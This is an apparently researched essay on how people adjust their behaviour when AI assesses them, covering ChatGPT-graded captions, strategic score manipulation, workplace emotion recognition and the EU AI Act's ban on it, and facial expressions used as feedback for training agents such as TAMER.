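People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote 22 more characters, but the student graders and ChatGPT disagreed about whether those captions were better. Length explains much of the disagreement. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about one point with the students and half a point with ChatGPT. At that rate, the extra length would have added about 0.22 points to the students' grades, but these captions scored only 0.10 higher. At equal length, both the students and ChatGPT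 gave higher grades to captions written for a human, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

This is what Almog and colleagues mean by lower quality. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because the writers chose how much to write and comparing captions of equal length ignores that part of what they changed. An employer who bought the captions and agreed with the students' grades would have done slightly better by telling writers that ChatGPT would judge them.

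Still, the experiment suggests that people change how much effort they make, not just how they present themselves. An employer who doubts that an applicant is analytical can give them a problem to solve. But if someone takes less care over a caption because a machine will grade it, improving the grader won't reveal the caption they would otherwise have written.

The clearest sign of reduced effort is that people pasted in text twice as often when they expected ChatGPT to grade them, presumably from a chatbot or another tool. Pasting accounts for the difference in writing time. It also explains why the student graders gave higher grades to captions written for ChatGPT, since they liked the pasted ones. When people wrote their own captions, they spent about as long on them for either grader. ChatGPT still gave higher grades to the ones written for a human, but the students' grades didn't differ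 significantly.

People may try less for an AI because its approval means less to them. When participants rated how happy a high score made them, regardless of the money, they averaged 4.41 out of 5 with a human grader and 4.09 with ChatGPT. In an exploratory part of Study 3, Goergen and colleagues similarly found that people said they would put less effort into a task for an AI assessor. Employers might accept some loss of effort to save time and money. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67 plus a day of programming, while the graduate students took an average of 54 hours and cost $6,480.

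### Why performing spoils a measurement

If all the applicants exaggerated equally, an employer could still rank them correctly. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyze what happens when they don't. In their model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how cheaply they can improve on it. Gaming ability is a broad term. Slides for Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* list skill at manipulation, how much a person stands to gain, and willingness to cheat. In a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), they use a formula that amounts to

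observed score = natural level + stakes × gaming ability

Here "stakes" combines how strongly the decision depends on the score with how easy the score is to manipulate.

Suppose Ruth and Tom apply for a job that calls for an analytical person. Ruth's natural level is 60 and Tom's is 50, but Ruth's gaming ability is 10 and Tom's is 30.

| Stakes | Ruth's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
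| 0.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 | 70 | 80 |

When nothing depends on the score, the employer can see that Ruth is more analytical than Tom. At stakes of 0.5 the employer can't tell them apart, and at stakes of 1 the employer hires Tom. If Tom's gaming ability were 10, the same as Ruth's, she would stay ten points ahead at any stakes. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends this to scores that combine several features. People distort each feature in proportion to their ability to distort it, so the damage comes from differences in that ability.

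The same thing happens across a large group. If gaming ability varies as much as natural levels do and is unrelated to them, natural levels account for all the variation in scores at stakes of 0, half at stakes of 1, and a fifth at stakes of 2.

The damage done by the AI assessment effect therefore depends on how much the shift differs between people, which can't be seen from the average shifts that Goergen and colleagues measured. In their Study 2, the effect was stronger among younger people and no longer detectable from about age 62. If this difference is real, older applicants could look less analytical than equally analytical younger ones because they exaggerate less. But the researchers tested many traits, and age was the only one with a significant result, so it could be a fluke.

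Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A designer chooses a rule for sorting people, and people who know the rule spend effort or money changing their data to get a better result, so the designer needs a rule that will still sort them well afterwards. Frankel and Kartik prove that a designer can do better by giving a score less weight than it would get if the designer kept updating the rule with fresh data until it stopped changing. In their illustration, an employer who ignored manipulation would use a weight of 1, and repeated updating would settle at 0.7, but the best weight might be 0.6. The lower weight gives people less to gain from manipulating the score, so they do it less and the score becomes more informative. The employer has to keep the weight at 0.6 even though the improved data would then seem to justify about 0.75.

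Higher stakes don't always make a score less informative, because gaming ability can itself be worth knowing about. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a Brazilian school exam that became an admission test for the country's top universities at different times in different states. The score gap between private and public school students grew by about 10% when the stakes rose, probably in part because private schools prepared their students for the test. But scores also became better at predicting who would stay in college and graduate, with correlations 10% to 30% stronger. Students who prepared for the exam seem to have learned things that helped them later, whereas job applicants learn nothing by ranking "analytical" first on a form.

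### Telling applicants the real criteria

Applicants who wrongly believe that an AI rewards analytical thinking will emphasize the wrong traits. An employer could correct this by telling them what the AI does reward. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), Goergen and colleagues recommend "radical transparency" about this, along with regular checks on whether candidates are becoming more alike. The mathbabe blog post *let them game the model* (2012) argues more generally for openness, using teacher evaluations and credit scores as examples, and says that people deserve to know how to improve their scores when the stakes are high. If a teacher can raise a score without teaching better, the model was already measuring the wrong thing, and openness makes that easier to see.

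In terms of the formula, disclosing the criteria makes gaming ability more equal, because applicants no longer gain an advantage by guessing them correctly, but it also makes the score easier to manipulate. Goergen and colleagues didn't test disclosure of real criteria. Their Study 5b comes closest, and in it people stopped presenting themselves as analytical and apparently began presenting themselves as intuitive.

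Klehe, König and colleagues (2008), in *Transparency in Structured Interviews*, tested what happens when applicants know which qualities a human interviewer is scoring. They interviewed 123 people in one study and 269 in another, mostly students and recent graduates practising for real applications. In both studies, people who knew the qualities, such as leadership and systematic planning, got better scores. Their answers also became more consistent. In the smaller study, the average correlation between scores on different types of question about the same quality rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Correlations between different qualities rose too, so some people may have given better answers overall.

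Participants in the larger study also did group discussions and an exercise in organizing events, without knowing the criteria for either. Interview scores predicted their performance in these tasks about equally well whether or not the interviewers had disclosed what they were looking for. Disclosure did no detectable harm to the predictions, but nobody was competing for a real job.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app tracked how participants used their phones, much as lending apps do to decide who gets credit. In some weeks, the researchers offered them up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they were high earners. The scoring rule rewarded making calls and penalized sending texts. When the researchers kept this rule secret, participants made about 7 fewer calls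 a week than usual and sent 14 more texts, both of which would lower their scores. When they saw the rule, they made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. Each of these averages is too noisy to be sure of on its own, but they are what we would expect if seeing the rule corrects people's mistaken guesses about what it rewards.

Disclosing an ordinary rule helped participants tailor their behavior to it, which made the app's guesses worse. The average prediction error rose by 23% across three traits (income, intelligence and overall phone activity). The researchers also built a rule designed to account for manipulation. They first paid participants to change one behavior at a time, to find out how easily they could do so. Texts were easy to manipulate, so the new rule gave them less weight. When the researchers disclosed this rule, its error was only about 8% higher than the ordinary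 rule's error when kept secret. People also differed widely in how easily they could manipulate their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

The two experiments probably had different results because some performances require the quality they are meant to show. One of Klehe's questions asked what people would do as the new head of a department whose staff lacked confidence in them. Giving a good answer takes some understanding of leadership, even if the person wouldn't act that way on the job. But people can send fewer texts regardless of their income. Disclosure should therefore do less harm when an AI scores a sample of someone's work than when it scores how they describe themselves.

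Keeping assessment criteria secret can also have a benefit. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* argues that candidates who can work out what an assessor wants may also be good at reading situations at work, so interviews may predict job performance partly because they reward this ability. This seems less likely to hold for AI assessors, because candidates can guess that an AI favors analytical people from a familiar stereotype alone, and the guess may be wrong.

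Honest answers are not always the most informative. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) compared interviews in which people answered as applicants with interviews in which they answered honestly. The applicants' answers better predicted academic performance, but the honest answers better predicted contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. An employer deciding whether to disclose its criteria therefore needs to know which kind of performance it cares about.

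Applicants have to keep up a performance only until the employer decides whether to hire them, while workers whose employers monitor their emotions may have to keep one up every day.

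## Workers whose emotions are monitored, and the European ban

MetLife, an American insurer, has for years used software that listens to its call-centre agents and prompts them to sound livelier or more sympathetic, so they have a reason to perform on every call.

### From a tone of voice to a manager's report

The software comes from Cogito, a company co-founded by Alex Pentland of MIT, who argued that the way people speak reveals how a conversation is going, whatever words they use. According to TIME, it tracks tone, pitch, word frequency and hundreds of other factors. It treats some of these as signs of mood. For example, according to MIT News, a caller's fast speech or interruptions may indicate annoyance, and an unusual series of long pauses may indicate disapproval or confusion.

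When the software detects a problem, a message appears on the agent's screen. A TIME reporter who tried it on a role-played call got a message to speak faster, then a suggestion to ask an open-ended question. When the man playing the customer began to sound strained, a pink heart appeared with the words "Think about how the customer is feeling. Try to relate." Agents who sound tired see a coffee cup, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*.

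An agent can obey the first of these messages without feeling any different, but the one with the heart calls for deep acting, which Delta's trainers also asked for.

The data also reach managers, who receive regular assessments of their staff. Magzter's *Need to Make a Decision Ask the Machine* describes a system that scores calls to show managers who may need to improve. MetLife told TIME that the data play no part in employee reviews. Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University, objected that such software could be used to justify firing someone based on an assessment that neither the worker nor the manager can check. MetLife's managers credit Cogito with a 13% improvement in customer satisfaction, but TIME mentions no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

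Burger King's system is simpler. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the company was testing headsets with a voice assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Patty answers questions about recipes and alerts managers when the drinks machine runs low. It also listens to drive-through conversations from when a car arrives until it leaves, according to The Jerusalem Post, and picks out phrases such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". The company chose these phrases after asking franchisees and guests how to measure friendliness. Gizmodo reported that managers can ask Patty for a friendliness score for a restaurant or a shift.

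Burger King says this is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". But if one person works the drive-through for a whole shift, the score for that shift is effectively an individual score. The company is working on ways to capture tone as well as words, according to HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*.

Some other restaurant systems do rank individual workers, and the rankings can affect their schedules, discipline and job security, according to an investigation of fast-food chains including Domino's and Papa Johns (summarised in QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns*, 2026). *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) reports that one of the apps in that investigation judges how warmly workers greet customers.

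It is hard to say how common emotion recognition is at work. UMSI's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), an article by Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan, says that more than half of large US employers use it. A year earlier, Roemmich and colleagues, including Andalibi, had cited an industry forecast that half of US employers would be using it by 2024 to monitor mental wellbeing. A forecast doesn't measure actual use, and many workers wouldn't know whether their emotions are being monitored.

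### What workers say they do

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 US workers in 2021, for about 90 minutes each. Six said their employers used software to infer how they felt. The other nine didn't know of any such software at their workplaces, so the researchers asked them to imagine that the monitoring they were already under, such as security cameras, could also detect emotions. Most of the first-hand evidence comes from four of the six: a teacher, a healthcare aide and two customer service representatives.

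The teacher taught high school remotely. Software analysed her voice and face during lessons, and the results counted towards her performance metrics. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and didn't want her employer to know, but her expressions could reveal it. So she had "to really be in control" of her face, and she lowered her voice to avoid sounding stressed or upset. The district told teachers when they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and warned them that they might not be rehired.

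The teacher had two reasons to perform. She had to look the way her employer wanted, and she wanted to keep her opinion to herself. This is a school case, but the software was watching her, not the pupils.

One of the customer service representatives said she was prompted during calls, much like the agents at MetLife. If she didn't sound perky enough, she would get a "whisper" telling her to smile more. The other worked at a call centre that used webcams to monitor emotions. He and his colleagues complained about it constantly, but only face to face, so that the employer couldn't record what they said. People can also perform for a system by giving their real opinions only where it can't record them.

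The nine workers without known monitoring expected much the same. An immigration officer feared that software would expose officers who disliked changes in policy. A social worker expected to have to watch her reactions for the software as well as for her clients. The two groups raised similar themes, which made Roemmich and colleagues more confident in the imagined cases. But the groups might also agree because they share general ideas about surveillance.

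In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) collected written answers from 395 US adults. They recruited 289 to match the population by age, sex and race, and chose the rest to include more people of color, people with mental illness, and transgender and non-binary people. Participants first rated how comfortable they would be with emotion recognition at work for various purposes, most of which sounded helpful, such as diagnosing illness early. They then described how they thought it could benefit or harm them.

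About 32% of respondents saw no benefit. According to Andalibi's article, 51% were concerned about privacy, 36% about employers believing wrong readings, and 33% about unfair job decisions. Only 7.6%, or about 30 people, said they would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the software. One wrote that she would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software" to keep her employer from knowing her mental state. Another 3.5%, including one person who was already retired, said they would refuse, for instance by quitting.

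The 7.6% figure is probably too low an estimate of how many people would perform. Corvite and colleagues asked participants about benefits and risks, not about what they would do, so the figure counts only those who raised the subject themselves. It could also be too high, because people don't always do what they predict. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to know whether participants would act this way in practice.

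Neither study observed anyone at work. The teacher's account is much better evidence than a prediction, but it is still a memory told to an interviewer. To test whether workers perform for the software, researchers could record the same workers before and after they learn about it, and have them keep private diaries of their feelings throughout. If the workers' faces became more cheerful but their diaries didn't, that would be good evidence of surface acting for the software.

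The closest thing to an outside observation concerns Ashley Moore, a MetLife agent. After she had used Cogito for about a year, her boyfriend noticed that she spoke more directly at home, without the "extra fluff". This suggests that the prompts changed how she talked, but it doesn't show whether she was hiding anything.

### What acting costs

Psychologists have measured the harms of emotional labour for decades, mostly among people who serve customers. *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined the results of 95 studies of surface acting, deep acting and the mismatch between what workers feel and what the job requires them to show.

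Surface acting and the mismatch were both linked to signs of poor wellbeing, such as emotional exhaustion, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.48. Correlations of that size account for roughly 15% to 23% of the variation in those signs. Both were also linked to slightly worse performance (−0.05 to −0.20). Deep acting was only weakly linked to poor wellbeing, and it was linked to better emotional performance (0.18) and more satisfied customers (0.37).

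These correlations don't show that faking causes exhaustion. Tired people may fake more because they lack the energy to work up a real feeling, and a bad job can cause both.

The link with exhaustion probably holds when software is watching, because showing a feeling you don't have takes effort whoever the audience is. Software could make the exhaustion worse by removing breaks. A flight attendant can stop smiling when no passenger is looking, but a webcam may stay on. One disabled participant in Corvite and colleagues' survey expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" (imitating behaviour that others consider normal), even when alone in the office.

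The findings on performance are less likely to carry over. Customers can tell when a smile is false, and they like the service less when it is. A program that counts "please" and "thank you" gives the same score to a warm "thank you" and a sarcastic one. A restaurant's friendliness score could therefore rise without its customers becoming any happier, and managers who relied on the score wouldn't notice.

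It is also risky to assume that deep acting for a machine would be harmless. The people in the 95 studies were mostly trying to feel warmly towards a customer in front of them, and may sometimes have succeeded because the customer was pleasant. Someone who has to feel content because a camera might detect discontent has nobody to feel warmly towards. Two of the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed described something like this, and neither made it sound easy.

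### When the score measures acting

If employers want polite greetings, acting is part of the job and it makes sense to measure it. Burger King doesn't need to know whether the employee at the window is happy. A media worker in the interviews made the same point from the worker's perspective, saying that if he did his job, how he felt "shouldn't really make a difference".

Emotion monitoring causes problems when an employer treats a score as a fact about what someone feels. At the call centre with webcams, one employee's performance review combined emotion tracking with other data and suggested that the employee was dissatisfied with the job. Managers then began to doubt whether that person could do it. The software may have misread the face of a satisfied employee, and a colleague who hated the job may have gone unnoticed by smiling at the camera all day.

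Barrett and colleagues found in their review that people often don't make the expected face when they feel an emotion. An expert cited by Tech Brew says that about one in three angry Americans scowl, and that people also scowl when they are concentrating. Suppose a worker is angry 10% of the time, scowls for a third of that time, and scowls for 5% of the remaining time because the work is hard. Software that detected every scowl and reported it as anger would miss two-thirds of the anger, and only about 43% of the scowls it reported would come from anger.

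Performing makes this worse. A worker who learns about the software will try not to scowl when angry, but may not notice scowling at a spreadsheet. If that halves the number of angry scowls and doesn't change the number of others, only about 27% of the remaining scowls will come from anger. The software would report fewer angry moments, which might look like better morale, but a larger share of its reports would be wrong.

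Even a correct reading of a worker's emotions can mislead an employer. An insurance claims adjuster pointed out that he might be upset at work about bad news in the family or about the cancellation of a favourite TV character.

Acting is also harder on some workers than on others. A manufacturing team lead told Roemmich and colleagues that people read her face as stoic or upset when she is happy. Corvite and colleagues cite research by Rhue in which emotion recognition software gave Black faces more negative labels no matter how much they smiled. In the terms of Frankel and Kartik's model, such workers have a lower natural level, so they must act more to get the same score. Those who also find acting exhausting will score even lower, though they are no less friendly.

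Many inventors claim that their emotion recognition software can reveal people's "true" feelings, including ones they are trying to hide. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) reports such claims in a study of 86 patent applications. Many of the applications treated the software's estimates as fact and proposed using them in decisions about hiring, firing or calling the police. One patent suggests that an employer could promote people with "a positive attitude towards customers" and lay off underperformers. A patent application describes what an inventor hopes to build, so these claims are weak evidence that the software works. But workers who believe the claims may still change how they behave.

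### Whether performing protects a private life

Roemmich and colleagues argue that emotional labour can protect workers' privacy over their emotions, which they call emotional privacy. A worker can show her employer a smile and keep her other feelings to herself. On this view, the teacher who controlled her face was exercising her autonomy, since she decided what the district would learn about her. The survey participant who planned to fake a smile said she didn't want her employer to know her mental state "unless I wished them to".

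The opposing view is that monitoring forces people to do this work and that they would be freer without it. The representative who got the whispers said that it "drains the snot out of" her. Consent didn't make the monitoring voluntary either. Staff at the call centre with webcams signed their employer's consent form because they thought they would otherwise lose their jobs.

The interviews support both views, sometimes through the same person. The teacher hid her disagreement about the lesson plan, but she also came to feel that she wasn't allowed to be angry at all. Teenagers would tell her that she looked fat or ask if she had a boyfriend, and if she got "a little heated" the district would investigate. The healthcare aide also felt unable to have certain feelings at work and called the pressure "overwhelming".

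How well performing protects workers therefore seems to depend on what they believe the software can detect. Workers who think it detects only facial expressions can use surface acting and go on feeling what they like. But if they think it can distinguish a false smile from a real one, they have to use deep acting, which means changing the feeling itself, and they lose the emotional freedom that performing was supposed to protect. An employer can get deep acting even with inaccurate software, as long as workers believe it works.

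Performing can also fail, and then people may lose more privacy than they would have without the software, because a wrong or incomplete reading can pressure them into revealing something it didn't detect. The healthcare aide gave a second-hand account of a pregnant colleague whom the system marked down for not being warm enough with patients. The colleague hadn't told her employer about the pregnancy, but felt forced to do so to explain her mood. She tried to seem more positive, and eventually had to leave.

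Not all the acting came from the monitoring. Both the healthcare aide and the representative who got the whispers are Black women who had to serve racist patients or customers. Roemmich and colleagues rightly count this as an extra burden, but the women also had their own reasons. The representative said she wanted to give such people the best service they had ever had, to change how they saw Black people. The aide thought staying calm was the right thing to do, though she said there were times when "you cannot take it anymore". Without monitoring, she could have stopped being cheerful at those times, at least once the patient was out of earshot, but the software made that riskier.

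MetLife's managers argue that monitoring can help people become better at their jobs. Christopher Smith, its head of global operations, said that Cogito "actually changes people's behavior without them knowing about it" and makes conversations more human (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI may not replace workers, but it could replace their managers*). People who change without knowing it aren't necessarily performing, but in one way the change is worse for their autonomy than a performance. The teacher knew which of her expressions were for the camera, whereas people who don't notice a change can't decide to reverse it.

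Yet the agents who spoke to TIME generally found the software helpful, and Moore didn't seem to mind talking differently at home. Some people want coaching, and MetLife said it kept the data out of reviews, whereas the teacher could lose her job. The agents may also have been tactful, since they were talking to a magazine about software their employer had chosen.

The interviews best fit the view that performing partly protects workers from a problem that monitoring creates. But performing takes effort, and it stops protecting them when they start to fear that the software can see what they feel. Andalibi argues in her article that better software wouldn't remove the need for this effort. Workers lose privacy and have to work harder to manage their emotions if the software is accurate, and they have to work to avoid being misread if it isn't.

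### What European law bans

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two kinds of reason for the ban. One is that the science is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express them the same way. The other is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor and could use the results against them, which would remain a problem even if more accurate software resolved the first.

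The article makes no exception for consent, so a signed form like the one at the call centre wouldn't make the monitoring legal.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Most importantly, the Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes data about someone's face, voice, posture or way of typing. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions biometric data, though the ban itself, in Article 5(1)(f), does not.

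| Use | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voices | Banned |
| Employees use emotion recognition for training, and the results can't affect their assessment or promotion | Allowed if the results don't go to human resources staff |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger through their voices | Outside the ban |
| Software infers emotions from the wording of a text | Outside the ban |
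| An employer infers emotions from how employees type | Banned |
| An employer monitors general stress levels or looks for burnout | Banned, despite the medical and safety exceptions |
| A school infers students' interest and attention from their expressions | Banned |

The exceptions for medical and safety purposes are narrow. A medical purpose means something like therapy, and safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use emotion recognition to catch staff who steal. The ban also covers job applicants. But it doesn't cover the detection of physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it doesn't ban systems that detect tired drivers or pilots.

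The Commission reads the ban as covering emotion detection from voice but not from wording, which leaves out a good deal of monitoring. Tech Brew mentions Aware, a tool that checks employees' Slack messages for "sentiment and toxicity". If such a tool uses only the words, the ban doesn't apply on that reading, even though employees have as much reason to write cheerfully for it as to smile for a camera. Data protection and employment law may still restrict such tools.

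The systems at MetLife and Burger King would be partly legal in Europe. Three of Cogito's features appear to fall outside the ban, because its message about speaking slowly doesn't necessarily involve any emotion, its coffee cup responds to tiredness, and the heart in TIME's test responded to the customer's voice. Detecting that an agent sounds irritated would be banned unless the company used the result only for training. MetLife's promise to keep the data out of reviews would then matter legally, and sending managers regular assessments could be a problem. Patty's count of polite phrases also seems to fall outside the ban, but Burger King would be much closer to breaking it if it inferred friendliness from employees' tone of voice.

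Treating customers differently from workers is also difficult in practice, because a phone call contains both voices and an employer that measures customers' anger can easily see which agents they were talking to. The agents might then have to perform to keep customers' anger scores down, even though the software never scores the agents' own emotions. The Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, which brings other duties, and requires whoever uses it to tell the people exposed to it.

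The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but it didn't propose changing this ban.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European ban, as Tech Brew notes, and only a handful of states require employers to disclose electronic monitoring. Many American employers can therefore use emotion recognition without telling anyone. Workers who don't know about the software won't perform for it, but they also can't choose to hide their feelings from it.

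## Facial expressions and button presses as training signals

People who train an agent, a program that plays a game or controls a robot, want it to learn from their reactions, so they have a reason to make those reactions clearer or stronger than they would otherwise be. Workers who control their faces for monitoring software usually want to reveal less. Researchers have studied how trainers adjust their reactions, both when they press buttons to give feedback and when a camera records their faces.

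### How TAMER learns from a trainer

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that lets people teach an agent without programming it. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. The agent learns from these presses to predict how much the trainer would reward each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

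After each press, the agent corrects its prediction for the action it took. In the simplest case, the correction is

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (reward given − old prediction)

Suppose a game character reaches a pit, and the agent predicts a reward of 0.4 for running and 0.3 for jumping. It runs, and the trainer presses the key for disapproval, which counts as −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for running falls to 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.4) = 0.26. Jumping now has the higher prediction, so the agent will jump next time. The agent bases its predictions on features such as the distance to the pit, so this update also changes its predictions for similar pits. If the trainer presses nothing, the predictions stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.

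People take a fraction of a second to react, so when an agent acts many times a second, TAMER divides each reward among the recent actions the trainer might have meant.

Most reinforcement learning agents try to maximize their total future reward, but the original TAMER agent considers only the next reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who approves of a move has already thought about where it leads. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) reported that a Tetris agent trained this way cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times as fast as the best agents that learned on their own.

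Trainers didn't always press a button just to judge a single move. Knox and Stone suggested that trainers whose Tetris agent wasn't doing what they wanted could punish more and reward less until it made the right move, then reward that move heavily. A trainer who took this advice would be performing in order to teach, punishing moves they might otherwise have let pass. TAMER still works with some such exaggeration, because the agent will act correctly as long as the trainer's preferred action has the highest predicted reward.

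### Faces in a science museum

TAMER trainers tend to press keys often at first and rarely later. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from trainers' faces instead. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The researchers kept 498 of them and excluded 63, mostly for not understanding the instructions, pressing keys at random or interrupting their families.

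Every visitor had agreed to be recorded and sat in front of a camera. The researchers told two of the four groups that the agent would learn from their faces as well as their key presses, and asked them to make a matching happy or sad face whenever they pressed a key. Two groups, including one of those told about faces, saw a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends training their own agents in the same room.

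In all four groups, only the key presses actually trained the agent, because the researchers couldn't yet read faces accurately enough in real time in a museum.

Afterwards, the researchers tracked 512 points on each face and measured how much these moved in the second before and the second after each key press. Visitors who were given the instruction about faces moved their mouths more than those who weren't. When there was also a leaderboard, the instruction increased movement in the upper cheeks and forehead too. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from the same two seconds of video whether the visitor was approving or disapproving, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

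| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Instruction about faces | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Instruction and leaderboard | 154 | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. The instruction raised accuracy by four percentage points without a leaderboard and by five with one. Li and colleagues attribute these increases to visitors exaggerating their expressions. They compared each group's accuracy with chance but not with the other groups' accuracy, so some of the difference could be noise.

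Since these visitors were following an instruction, the result doesn't show that they would choose to teach with their faces. The researchers could have tested this by telling visitors only that the agent could see them.

The leaderboard raised accuracy more than the instruction did, although nobody had asked the visitors who saw only the leaderboard to make faces. They sat facing away from their families, so they probably weren't performing for them either. Perhaps they cared more about how Mario did when they could win or lose. If so, a livelier face can come from stronger feeling as well as from performing, and video alone doesn't show which.

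The researchers also simulated training the agent from faces by replacing each key press with the network's prediction. In three groups, Mario did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, he scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every press was correctly labeled as positive or negative. Finishing a level was worth 100 points, so even the better result was modest. The network's task was also easier than it would be in practice, because it had to interpret faces only when people had pressed a key and never had to distinguish a smile about Mario from one about something a child had said.

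Facial expressions have worked better as a training signal when a single person learned to use them that way. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had one well-trained user teach an agent to choose the right grip for picking up objects in a simulation. They asked the user to be "as expressive as possible" and to press a button when the agent behaved wrongly. When every object in a test was new, the user pressed the button about 137 times with an agent that could see their face, and about 624 times with one that couldn't.

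The agent that could see the user's face learned to keep switching grips until the user made a "go ahead" expression, so the face worked like an extra button. This saved the user a lot of pressing, but giving explicit feedback still took effort because they had to keep making the right expression at the right moment.

### Learning from unposed reactions

Some researchers want to avoid that effort by using reactions that people have anyway. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) did this with a model that draws simple sketches, such as cats and crabs. A web app showed sketches to 28 people and recorded their facial expressions by webcam. The researchers then trained a second network to steer the model towards sketches that should produce more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration.

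The researchers chose these expressions after a pilot study in which seven people also rated the sketches. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and negatively with concentration (−0.58). Concentration looks like frowning, so the training penalised sketches that people had to puzzle over.

The retraining worked fairly well. In a later test with 79 users, people preferred the retrained model's sketch 2,843 times and the original model's 1,770 times (62% to 38%). Neither the users nor the experimenters knew which model had drawn which sketch. The retrained model drew cats with bigger, smiling faces. The users' preferences are better evidence than a rise in their smiling would have been, because a model trained to make people smile might do so without drawing anything they like.

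But smiles sometimes misled the model. Some people smiled at the mere idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own face on the screen. One user smiled broadly at a scribble. As people saw more sketches, they also showed more signs of sadness and fewer signs of concentration, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues took more care to avoid deliberate signals. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned them $6 for each passenger it picked up, but cost them $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. They held their earnings in poker chips, which the researchers hoped would make gains and losses feel real. The researchers told them that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes" but didn't say the reactions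 would be used to train an agent.

The taxi was programmed to drive badly, sometimes heading for roadblocks or parked cars as though they were worth $6. A neural network learned to use the participants' faces and head movements to predict which kind of event had just happened. On new recordings of the same people, it ranked passengers, roadblocks and parked cars by value significantly better than chance. It could also recognise which of a robot arm's attempts to sort rubbish were going well, though it had learned only from people watching the taxi.

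In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that used their reactions to update its guesses about what they wanted. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random would have. Beating random driving is a low standard, but the result suggests that a machine can get some useful information from people who aren't trying to teach it.

Even people found the facial expressions hard to interpret. Six of the researchers watched recordings of participants' faces, with the objects on the screen disguised, and tried to work out which objects were valuable. Five did better than chance on average, but only one of those results was statistically significant.

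People often smiled while watching the taxi, but their smiles were a poor guide to whether it had just gained or lost money. Zadok and colleagues had used smiles as a positive signal in their driving simulator, and the sketch viewers did smile more at sketches they liked. The results may differ because of what people were watching. People who like a funny drawing have a reason to smile, but people also smile when they are frustrated, for instance when the taxi hits a parked car and they lose money.

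### When people find out what the camera is for

People in both experiments knew about the camera, and some may have suspected that a machine was learning from them. The sketching app's web address included the phrase "facial feedback for AI", and 13 of the 17 people who watched the taxi had taken classes in AI or studied it in some other technical way. Neither team compared people who knew about the learning with people who didn't, so it remains unclear how people would act if they knew.

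Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to them may change their reactions to manipulate it. Their example is a robot that tries to move through a busy hospital without getting in anyone's way. Someone who scowled whenever it came near might teach it to avoid a corridor where other people needed it.

Many people who knew would presumably exaggerate reactions they really had, as the museum visitors did, rather than try to manipulate the system. This could help if the developers trained the system on exaggerated faces, but Cui and colleagues' network was trained on reactions from people who had no apparent reason to exaggerate. If a user exaggerated a frown to be helpful, the network might interpret it as a much worse outcome than the user meant, or fail to recognise it at all. Other users might keep their faces still because they dislike being watched.

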